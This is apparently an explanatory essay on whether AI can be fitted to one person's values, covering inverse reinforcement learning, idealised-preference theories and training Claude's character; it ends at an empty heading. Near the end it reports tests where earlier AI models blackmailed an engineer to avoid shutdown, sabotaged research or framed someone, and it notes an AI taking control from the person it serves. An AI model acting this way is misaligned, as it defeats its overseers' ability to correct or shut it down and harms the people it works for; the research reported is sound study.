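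The deeper disagreement is over whether past choices should affect what is rational now. Gustafsson assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, so having already given up an egg and a dollar gives her no reason to refuse the egg now. It is also hard to say how an agent that always follows Thornley's policy differs from one that has come to prefer the album to the egg. Still, Thornley seems right in his main claim that no theorem shows that a capable agent must be free of gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson's own arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

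This protects Ruth only where she cannot compare two things, which may account for some of her apparent irrationality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data developers use to align AI systems generally come from forced choices, which do not let people answer that two options are incomparable. Forcing an answer can make a fully rational person look irrational. But Ruth does compare the chickens, and her preferences among them run in a circle, so the butcher could still charge her for trading one for another until she is back where she started.

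Competition might still make agents more coherent, even where no theorem shows that they must be. Levine suggests that over time it may select for agents that look like maximizers, because the others lose resources. Levine also says the classical picture has a serious drawback because it assumes unlimited computing power. Any real agent, including a very capable AI, can only approximate that picture.

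An AI could also satisfy the axioms trivially. Armstrong observes that any agent making a finite number of decisions can be regarded as maximizing some utility function. Engineers could give an AI a function worth 1 if it always does what Ruth would do and 0 otherwise. The AI would be coherent, but it would still go round the circle of chickens and pay the butcher. This works because the function ranks whole histories of behaviour rather than chickens, and it ensures only that the AI's actions match Ruth's.

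### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps an AI should follow the plan Ruth would choose after thinking properly, rather than one she already has. The philosopher John Rawls took this approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defining a person's good by her *rational plan of life*. This plan has to satisfy some principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means and preferring whichever of two routes to the same end is more likely to succeed. Of the plans that do, it is the one she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had carefully considered the consequences.

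Rawls's plan is looser than a utility function. It ranks a person's main aims in life and leaves the details until they matter. Ruth's plan might put her daughter first, then the house, then eating less meat by the time she is fifty, and she could follow it while giving contradictory answers to Allais's questions. The plan doesn't have to be admirable either. Rawls considers a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that this is the man's good.

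Other philosophers developed similar *ideal-preference theories*. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for Ruth is what a fully informed and clear-headed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend these theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. The theories are appealing partly because they reflect ordinary practice. *On the limits of idealized values* notes that people thinking about value often ask what they would think if they understood the situation better or were not blinded by some emotion.

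*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) turned the idea into a proposal for AI. The AI would work out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. The personal version does the same for one individual. It is a way for an AI to find out what is good for her, whereas philosophers like Railton were trying to define what it is for something to be good for a person.

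In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky explains the procedure with the example of a glass of bleach. If Ruth believes the glass holds water, an accurate model of her predicts that she will drink it. If the AI can separate what she ultimately wants from what she believes, it can replace her beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones, and the model then predicts that she will choose water. The AI can also simulate her thinking for longer and with more self-knowledge. But Yudkowsky concedes that extra knowledge and time may not turn a messy human model into a coherent utility function. This is a large concession, because people who give Allais's contradictory answers already know all the odds and have no false belief for the AI to correct.

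David Velleman raised another difficulty by arguing that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them, so full information does not determine one response. Ruth could learn about slaughter from a table of figures or from a film. The film would probably put her off chicken for a month and the table would not, even if both were accurate.

Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed version of a person would have any authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how this feels to them, but if she has none herself, she may not care about that self's advice. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser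 could exist. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness, it would have to appreciate each from the inside, and a mind flexible enough to do that might have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is puzzling, not that it is impossible, and that her arguments affect only theories that require a person to know everything about her options. They might not apply to a theory based on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing.

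David Sobel's objections are closer to engineering problems, and Yudkowsky answers each of them. One is that informed versions of a person may disagree. Yudkowsky would model as many versions as the hardware allows and have them settle matters in something like a parliament, an idea he takes from Bostrom. Sobel also argues that nobody can judge between two lives without having lived both, and that the order of living them would affect the verdict. Yudkowsky is not sure that having lived a life makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would strongly favour taking it, but he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him some. An adviser that had to forget the first life to live the second might judge badly as a result, but a program wouldn't have to forget.

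Sobel's last objection is that an idealized self might find the actual person's life so poor by comparison that it would advise her to die. Yudkowsky traces this to the way people weigh losses, which they feel about two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains. The idealized self therefore sees an ordinary life as an enormous loss. Experimenters can exploit this weighting to produce circular preferences, so an AI would have to remove it anyway to get a consistent result. Removing it answers Sobel's objection, but it would also take something from Ruth. She would refuse to exchange her house for a slightly better one, and her reluctance to lose what she has may be a large part of her love for it.

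### Does reflection give one answer?

Yudkowsky's parliament presupposes that Ruth's informed versions might disagree. One version might read a philosopher on animal suffering before visiting a friend's farm, while another visits the farm first. They could then reach different views about meat, and each could find the other's reasoning weak. A commenter on the proposal asks why voting should settle disputes within one person when few people think it settles them between people. Majority votes among three versions of Ruth could also go in a circle, as they did among the three voters over the park, the school and the clinic.

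The computer engineer Wei Dai lists the possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. In the first two there are facts about what everyone should value, as the Kantian believes. The next two matter most for fitting an AI to one person:

- There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to translate emotions, drives, vague moral intuitions and circular preferences into proper preferences.
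- There are no facts of either kind. A person can only think about what she wants her future self or her AI to prefer until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her own psychology. If she thought for long enough, she would settle on one answer.

Dai finds it plausible that the translation facts exist, because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. He does not claim to know which alternative is true.

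If there are translation facts, Ruth doesn't need an upload for this purpose. An AI that knew the rules and had a good enough record of her drives and emotions could work out her preferences, including which part of the chicken circle to give up. An upload might do worse, because it would have only Ruth's talent for philosophy and might never discover the rules or care to look for them.

If only Ruth's own reflection can settle the question, an outsider has no rules to apply, and something has to do the thinking she would do. An upload could do this faster than Ruth could, but it isn't necessary, because she could do it herself and tell the AI what she decided. A model that predicted her conclusions would also be enough, although if her values are nearly as complicated as her mind, an accurate model might have to be close to an emulation.

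Dai's fifth alternative is that reflection doesn't lead a person to a single set of values. Where she ends up might depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she began, or on the order in which she met the arguments. Ruth could then reach any of many sets of values, and an upload would reach one of them. The sixth alternative is that there are no facts even about what is rational. This would undercut the original objection, because there would be no fact that an agent with one consistent plan was more rational than Ruth.

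### Ruth as she is, or a tidier Ruth

The simplest reply to the objection is that an upload could be as inconsistent as the original. In a comment on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Dai expects uploads to have motives similar to those of existing people, apart from random drift or corruption. A faithful upload of Ruth would choose 1a and 2b, and it would have her circular preferences among the chickens. It wouldn't be a rational agent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but neither is Ruth, and she asked for a mind like hers. The objection shows that a perfect maximizer of chicken, money and safety cannot fit her exactly, but another kind of artificial mind still might.

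An upload might lose more from the inconsistency than Ruth does. She buys one chicken a week, and after going through the butcher's offers once or twice she would lose patience and go home. An upload that ran a thousand times faster and traded all day would meet far more people with a reason to look for circular preferences in its values, so it might want to remove them. The commenter who doubts that people have goals also asks what it would mean to keep such loose values while improving oneself. An upload that began to edit its own mind would have to answer that question.

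To make Ruth's preferences consistent, someone has to decide which ones to give up. She can break her circle by dropping any one of three. If she stops minding the extra four dollars, she buys the free-range chicken. If she no longer thinks free-range is worth two dollars more than barn-reared, she buys the barn-reared one. If she no longer thinks barn-reared is worth two dollars more than caged, she buys the caged one. She can also repair her answers to Allais by changing either the first or the second. That already makes six consistent versions of Ruth, each of which keeps most of her preferences, but they differ over which chicken to buy and which gambles to take.

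The engineers therefore have to choose between matching Ruth's actual preferences, including the circular ones, and matching a consistent version of them. If Ruth decides which preferences to give up, the result may fit her on reflection. If there are translation facts, an AI could apply them on her behalf. Otherwise the engineers have to decide, and some of the finished mind's preferences will come from them.

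## Can a person's values be read from their behaviour or their brain?

The engineers first have to find out what Ruth prefers, whether they want her actual preferences or a tidier version of them. In December 2008 Yudkowsky and Dai argued about where that information could come from, in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of Yudkowsky's positions on AI. Dai asked why Yudkowsky seemed to regard moral growth, the way people's values develop as they learn and reflect, as a less serious problem than intelligence. Dai said that research on intelligence could draw on probability theory and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but he saw no equivalent for morality.

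Yudkowsky replied that intelligence and morality come from different places. Engineers can build intelligence from general principles because it has to be rational, but not human. His morality, he said, is "only physically written down in my brain", and everyone else's is likewise written only in their own. An AI would have to get it by scanning brains or by studying their "causal shadows", such as the words people write. He added that a machine with a slightly wrong idea of intelligence can notice its plans failing and correct itself, but it cannot work out the details of human morality by logic or by looking at the nonhuman world. "Morality does not compress," he wrote. Dai objected that morality obviously has regularities. Yudkowsky conceded that it compresses, in a sense, to the evolutionary process that produced it plus many accidents, but said that running the same Earth again wouldn't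 necessarily produce anything like humans.

Dai's better objection was that Yudkowsky's conclusion didn't follow. Even if the information exists only in brains, people need not let an AI extract it without understanding it themselves. They could first learn to describe someone's morality from a brain scan, behaviour or words, check the description for flaws, and only then program the AI. This objection seems right, because Yudkowsky's argument shows where Ruth's values are but not how to extract them or check whether an attempt has worked.

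### From choices to rewards

The standard method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. It describes a person by a *policy*, a rule that gives her action in each situation, and looks for a *reward function* that would explain the policy by assigning a number to each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who suggested in 2000 that the rewards might help to model how humans and animals learn, and that an artificial agent could act on them. A reward function is often much shorter than a policy, and it can apply to situations in which the person's behaviour has not been observed. If the engineers knew how much weight Ruth gave to taste, price and killing, they could predict that she would buy chicken grown from cells, even though it appears on none of her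 receipts.

Early versions assumed that the person acts optimally. Many later ones assume that she is *noisily rational*, meaning that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose that Ruth buys chicken on nine Thursdays out of ten and lentils on the tenth. Then

e^(V(chicken) − V(lentils)) = 9,

so chicken is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than lentils. This copes with occasional slips, but not with a weakness that recurs every week. If Ruth would rather buy lentils and gives in at the smell of the rotisserie, the method takes each lapse as further evidence that she likes chicken.

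In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, human and robot play for the same reward, and the human may take into account that the robot is learning from her. In the paperclip example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she first makes two items while the robot watches. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that started with no idea of θ then infers only that θ is below a half, estimates it at a quarter, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that she likes both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

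*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found similar behaviour in a simulated kitchen, where the human sometimes waited because picking up an ingredient was more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper states that its methods are still far from aligning an AI's values with a person's in the real world. Teaching also gives the robot more to get right, because it has to know how Ruth's actions relate to her wishes when she is trying to inform it as well as when she is shopping.

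### Five explanations of one dinner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this relation is something behaviour alone can never reveal. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into actions and contains all her rationality, biases and weaknesses. Her policy π is the result of applying one to the other:

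p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π. Suppose that on Thursday Ruth can have chicken, lentils or no dinner, and has chicken. Here are five pairs that explain it:

| Explanation | Chicken | Lentils | No dinner | Planner | What an AI maximizing these rewards would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Chicken |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Anything but chicken |
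| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes chicken whatever the rewards are | Anything or nothing |
| Weak-willed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Adds 0.5 to whatever smells of roasting, then takes the highest | Lentils |
| Weak-willed, reversed | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | Reverses every sign, then does the same as the weak-willed planner | No dinner |

The first three work for any policy. The rational one uses the trick that let any behaviour satisfy the axioms, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth does in each situation and 0 for everything else. Reversing both the rewards and the planner produces the same observable behaviour, because the two reversals cancel. The indifferent planner ignores its rewards, so it is compatible with every reward function, including one on which Ruth wants as much slaughter as possible.

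Two familiar kinds of ambiguity are milder than this. The first is that rewards, like utilities, have an arbitrary zero point and unit. The second is that several rewards may explain a rational person's choices in one setting, though watching her in others can narrow them down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the person is observed in environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways, the inferred rewards carry over to new environments, even if the true reward remains partly unknown. More observation doesn't help when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation, and all five explanations still fit.

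An AI that guesses Ruth's rewards wrongly can serve her badly. An AI's *regret* is the difference between what its actions achieve under her true rewards and the best it could have achieved. Adapting a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

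### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the perverse Ruth looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Ruth does is a billion characters long. No pair of planner and rewards that explains her behaviour can be much shorter, because adding one line that applies the planner to the rewards would turn the pair into such a program. The rational, perverse and indifferent explanations each consist of the original program plus a few lines, such as a simple loop that picks the action with the highest reward, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be.

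The weak-willed explanation probably needs more detail than the table gives. The table's version has one weakness in one situation, but a full version would have to give the size of every bias Ruth has. Experimenters have found, for example, that thinking of the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Any believable account of a person has to include such facts and specify how far each one counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation needs this much detail but don't prove it, and their result about reversal doesn't depend on it. However long the true explanation is, its reverse is longer by only a couple of minus signs, so preferring the simpler explanation cannot distinguish what Ruth wants from its opposite.

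The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation was a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complicated would exclude the three simplest explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ruth is indifferent on weekdays and rational at weekends.

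The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion less formally. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, engineers have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and they must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers even this problem wide open. More data and computing make a model of Ruth more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model would do exactly what she does, mistakes included. To serve her better than she serves herself, an AI needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can work out which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Improving the accuracy of its predictions won't identify those mistakes, because the rational and the weak-willed explanations predict her behaviour equally well.

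He also doesn't expect to find the answer by asking what the human brain is built to optimize, since that is most likely reproductive success. He does think that inference works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is good enough, but it probably wouldn't work for designing a city. Choosing Ruth's dinner seems like a narrow task too, unless it involves deciding whether she ought to eat meat.

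### Concepts that examples leave open

Perhaps the engineers could skip the choices and have Ruth label examples of what she cares about. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something like this for humanity. Machines would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build this recognition into more powerful machines as their basic emotional value. Yudkowsky objects in *Magical Categories* that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do and would not be fooled.

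Yudkowsky was unconvinced because labelled examples never single out one concept. Each of Ruth's meals could be described by three yes-or-no features: whether it contains meat, whether an animal suffered for it, and whether she saw the animal. That gives eight kinds of meal, and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. If she labels four kinds, 16 of those ways fit her labels, and they differ on the other four kinds. A small black-and-white photograph has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible photographs, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. The concept the machine learns depends on how it generalizes from the labels.

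Yudkowsky tells a story, whose source he has never found, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted all the photographs the researchers had kept out of its training, but it failed the army's tests because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

More careful photography would fix that, but a second difficulty is that some cases raise considerations that played no part in the labelling. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not settle whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody then could breathe for years with so little of the brain working. Similarly, Ruth's reactions to abattoir footage leave open what she would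 think of a chicken bred to feel no pain. She may have no view until someone asks her, and her answer may depend on values that none of her labels involved.

Hibbard's confidence about recognition has held up fairly well. A current AI model trained on a large part of what people have written would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. But Yudkowsky also argues that perfect recognition would not be enough. A weak AI that valued human smiles could get them only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work, but a superintelligent one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. An AI may know exactly what Ruth means by happiness and still pursue whatever its makers rewarded.

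### Assumptions about people

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so these problems don't make values unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone doesn't supply them. Even a weak one, that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, excludes the perverse Ruth. Other researchers have suggested starting from the values that all mammals share.

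The hard choice is between the rational Ruth and the weak-willed one, because people also disagree about which she is. Her butcher may think she is rational, while her vegetarian sister thinks she is weak-willed. An AI that agreed with the sister would have a reason to take over Ruth's shopping. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

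Detailed assumptions about psychology let the AI infer more, but they can mislead it if they are wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes theoretical work showing that an incorrect model of how people behave almost always yields incorrect rewards, and that where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, though not necessarily the person's own.

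Schwarzer and colleagues try to do without a model of psychology. They train a neural network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of good and bad behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward. If someone always overshoots a target by ten centimetres, the network can learn to place the target ten centimetres short of where she stops, without any theory of why she overshoots. The method came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test of inference from flawed behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it recovered the goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor those were.

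This improves on assuming that people are noisily rational, and it is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. Ruth's case has no such known rewards, since an experimenter can ask people to move a block to a shelf and watch them try, but cannot give someone a known amount of love for a daughter. The method also requires the behaviour it is applied to to come from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on, and abattoirs and house fires have little in common with moving blocks to shelves. For values like Ruth's, the reward labels would have to come from what people say about themselves.

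### What people say about their mistakes

If Ruth says on Friday that she wishes she had bought the lentils, most people would take that as evidence for the weak-willed explanation. An AI could do the same only by assuming that such remarks are usually sincere and well informed. What Ruth says is also behaviour that needs explaining. Christiano's table already includes her answer to every question anyone could ask her, and the perverse Ruth would give the same answers.

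The assumption is reasonable, though people's judgements about their own rationality are not very stable. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answers to Allais's choices were rational. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. Other researchers have found that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people overlook some of their own biases. If an AI asked Ruth whether eating chicken was a lapse, she might give one answer after a question about animals and another after a question about money.

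Armstrong later set out a research programme for synthesizing this material into a utility function for one person's preferences. It starts from *partial preferences*, the small comparisons people make in their heads. Standing at the meat counter, Ruth imagines telling her sister about dinner and feels that lentils would be less embarrassing. She also imagines her daughter refusing to eat them. Each comparison concerns only a few features of the situation and holds the rest fixed. The programme would collect many of these comparisons, partly by asking brief hypothetical questions that leave little room for manipulation, and weight them by how strongly Ruth holds them. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to care more about animals, would adjust the weights.

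Armstrong hopes for an adequate result and doesn't claim that there is one correct answer. That is sensible, since the previous section found that two small inconsistencies in Ruth could be resolved into six consistent versions of her. It also makes part of the result depend on his rules for combining the comparisons. The programme's main advantage over inference from behaviour is that it uses what goes on inside her. But whoever carries it out must find the comparisons in her mind, and her own reports of them are incomplete.

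### What a brain scan would add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether looking inside the brain would help. They give an example in which it might. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only an unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as though he has one, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the probabilities of the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two possible rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

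If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half.

Data from Ruth's brain could similarly distinguish between the explanations of her dinner. If she is indifferent, she picks up the chicken by habit, without comparing it with anything, while if she is weak-willed, she considers the lentils and then gives in to the smell. The scan might also pick up desires that she is reluctant to reveal in what she says or does.

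But reading Alice's code works only if a variable called "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. Philosophers call this the problem of *symbol grounding*, and it is harder to solve in a brain, where nothing has a name. Researchers would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, probably by recording Ruth's brain while she looked at things they had already labelled. The labels would again fit many concepts. For example, a pattern that appears whenever she sees an animal in pain might stand for pain, for animals or for wanting to leave the room.

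Suppose the engineers have a complete and correct account of how Ruth comes to buy chicken. It includes one process that responds to the smell, another that responds to the thought of the bird, and a third that decides between them, usually in favour of the smell. The engineers still can't determine from this account whether the smell shows something Ruth values or interferes with what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap between behaviour and reward to Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be, and the same gap remains when the description is of neurons. The engineers have to fill it with an assumption, such as that Ruth values whatever she would endorse after calm reflection, or whatever moves her most strongly. A full brain scan would let them apply either assumption much more accurately, but they could not determine from the scan which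 one to use.

An AI meant to serve Ruth better than she serves herself has to separate her values from her mistakes, but a copy of her does not, because it would have both her rewards and her planner, however anyone divided them. A commenter on *Magical Categories* asked why an AI could not be exactly the same as Hibbard. The reply was that the world already has a Hibbard, and that people want something far more intelligent with the same values. Engineers who try to make a copy of Ruth more intelligent than she is also have to decide which of her habits of thought to improve and which to leave alone.

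## Can a designed mind acquire human values without copying anyone?

Ruth was born with some drives and an ability to learn, and she developed her values through experience. If engineers cannot read those values off her behaviour or her brain, they might instead imitate the brain's motivational machinery to build a mind that develops values as she did. Or they might start with a language model, which has learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and train it to have a particular character. Neither method copies a brain, so the resulting values might be broadly human without being Ruth's.

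### A system that learns and a system that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts out random and learns everything a person comes to know in her lifetime. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and its workings are innate. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, much like a reward function in reinforcement learning. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and Ruth's may learn in similar ways, but they learn different things because different things reward them. A contributor to Asterisk made a related proposal in 2016, that evolution probably gave the brain many specific measures of error, each training a different part of the cortex.

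The difficulty is getting the steering subsystem to respond to other people's feelings. Ruth's concept of her daughter is an unlabelled pattern of activity that her cortex learned, so her genes cannot specify a reward for when that pattern appears together with the pattern for happiness. Researchers face the same symbol-grounding problem when they scan a brain. Evolution must have solved it, because people care about each other, and Byrnes wants to explain the solution in enough detail to program it.

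### From spiders to compassion

Byrnes begins his explanation with the fear of spiders. Circuits in the brainstem detect simple patterns of shape and movement that usually mean a spider, and set off a feeling of alarm. Other circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts go with the alarm, so that eventually Ruth jumps when someone warns her that a spider is behind her. These learning circuits have to link the alarm to the right thoughts. If Ruth were daydreaming about a pop singer when a spider appeared, she might end up afraid of the singer. Byrnes proposes that the alarm forces her attention onto the spider, and that the circuits learn only while she is attending to what she sees.

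He thinks compassion uses the same components. Some innate circuits that detect faces, voices and the way people walk turn on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". This signal briefly cuts off Ruth's attention to her own bodily feelings, so any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is probably one she attributes to the other person, and the steering subsystem can respond to it as such. When her daughter winces, Ruth's brain simulates the pain for a fraction of a second. Ruth finds this unpleasant because an innate setting marks her daughter as a friend, and she would find it pleasant if the setting marked the girl as an enemy.

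In a 2025 sequel, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, based on the friend-or-enemy setting and whether the other person is thinking about Ruth.

| | The other person is not thinking about Ruth | The other person is thinking about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
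| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy of this kind would explain Ruth's behaviour in front of the television. Another creature's suffering is unpleasant to her, and she can end the unpleasantness either by relieving the suffering or by ceasing to notice it. Byrnes says people stop noticing by looking away, or by coming to see the victim as an enemy, as unimportant, as not really a person, or as doing fine. So an AI with a faithful version of this drive might also switch off the television.

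Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, but says his confidence falls as the explanation becomes more specific. He calls the examples of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. His suggestion of where in the hypothalamus to look for the "thinking of a person" signal is a guess. In May 2026 he released a third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still subtitled "a sketch". An engineer could try out the general idea now, but could not yet program human compassion from it.

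### What all mammals want

Drives could also help an AI that learns about people by watching them, because such an AI needs assumptions about what people are likely to want. Sarma and Hay proposed a way to supply some of these assumptions in 2017, and *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) summarized it later that year. The proposal divides human values into the values of mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. An AI could start from what neuroscience knows about the mammalian part and refine it by observation. It would then need fewer examples and, if it was already acting in the world, would do less harm while it learned.

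Suppose an AI sees Ruth comfort her crying daughter and tries to work out whether she cares about the girl or wants some quiet. Each such observation is three times as likely if she cares. If the AI starts out 1% sure that she cares, it needs nine observations to become 99% sure. If it starts at 90%, because mammals generally look after their young, it needs three. But the AI can only use its starting assumptions to choose between the rational and perverse explanations of her dinner.

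Those assumptions may be wrong. Sarma and his co-authors acknowledge that scientists disagree about how much of emotion is innate. Some trace emotions to programs that evolution has conserved across species, while others, such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, think that people mostly construct them through social inference. Sarma and his co-authors therefore want researchers to replicate the most important findings before anyone designs an AI around them. If Barrett is right, the mammalian starting point and Byrnes's steering subsystem would both explain less of what Ruth feels, and her upbringing would explain more.

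Even from a correct list of mammalian drives, we would learn little about Ruth in particular, because the list would describe other people equally well and dogs to some extent.

### Human capability without human restraint

An engineer who imitates the brain might reproduce the part that makes people capable and leave out the part that restrains them. In Byrnes's division, for example, the engineer could build the learning subsystem and attach any reward function to it. An upload made without its steering subsystem would have a similar problem.

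Byrnes regards brain-like AI as the main danger. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a review of his year's work published in December, keeps the previous year's threat model with minor updates. That model attributes human intelligence to a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which he considers more powerful than language models. He has warned that whoever reproduces this algorithm will have to give it a reward function and won't know what to write. His low estimate of language models has become harder to defend as they have improved, but his worry about brain-like AI doesn't depend on it.

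Designers can answer the objection by also building the steering subsystem, which supplies the innate drives. This is why Byrnes studies social instincts. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, so a learner with human drives can too. Byrnes thinks that growing up in a loving human family could not make an AI safe if it lacked these drives.

Kind people are good evidence that restraint can come from drives and experience, but they all live among others who have roughly equal power and think at about the same speed. At the end of 2025, Byrnes's biggest concern about this plan was that social instincts might have good effects only while such conditions lasted. According to his own theory, people feel less sympathy for those who seem unimportant to them, so an AI that thought a thousand times faster than Ruth might come to regard her much as she regards a chicken. He also said then that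 he did not yet know what an AI with something like human social instincts would do, and that the plan had severe problems that might have no solution.

### Training a character

Developers already try to train language models to have good values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how to do this for Claude, Anthropic's AI. The goal was for Claude to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model read a company's email, learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to expose him.

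The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, were mostly to blame. In a test where the model acted on its own, it seemed to treat the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as AIs do in such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then used three such tests to compare several kinds of further training. The tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

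| Further training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

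The first set of examples had little effect, even though the AI behaved well in all of them. Answers that also explained what was wrong with the tempting option worked much better. The advice conversations did as well as the largest set of temptations with about 1/28 of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. They also produced the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Their quality depended mainly on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree as closely as possible with the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

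In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Some described how the AI character felt during a difficult conversation and how it handled criticism. In a separate test, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. They conclude that a model learns more from the principles behind good behaviour than from demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

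### How far the training carries over

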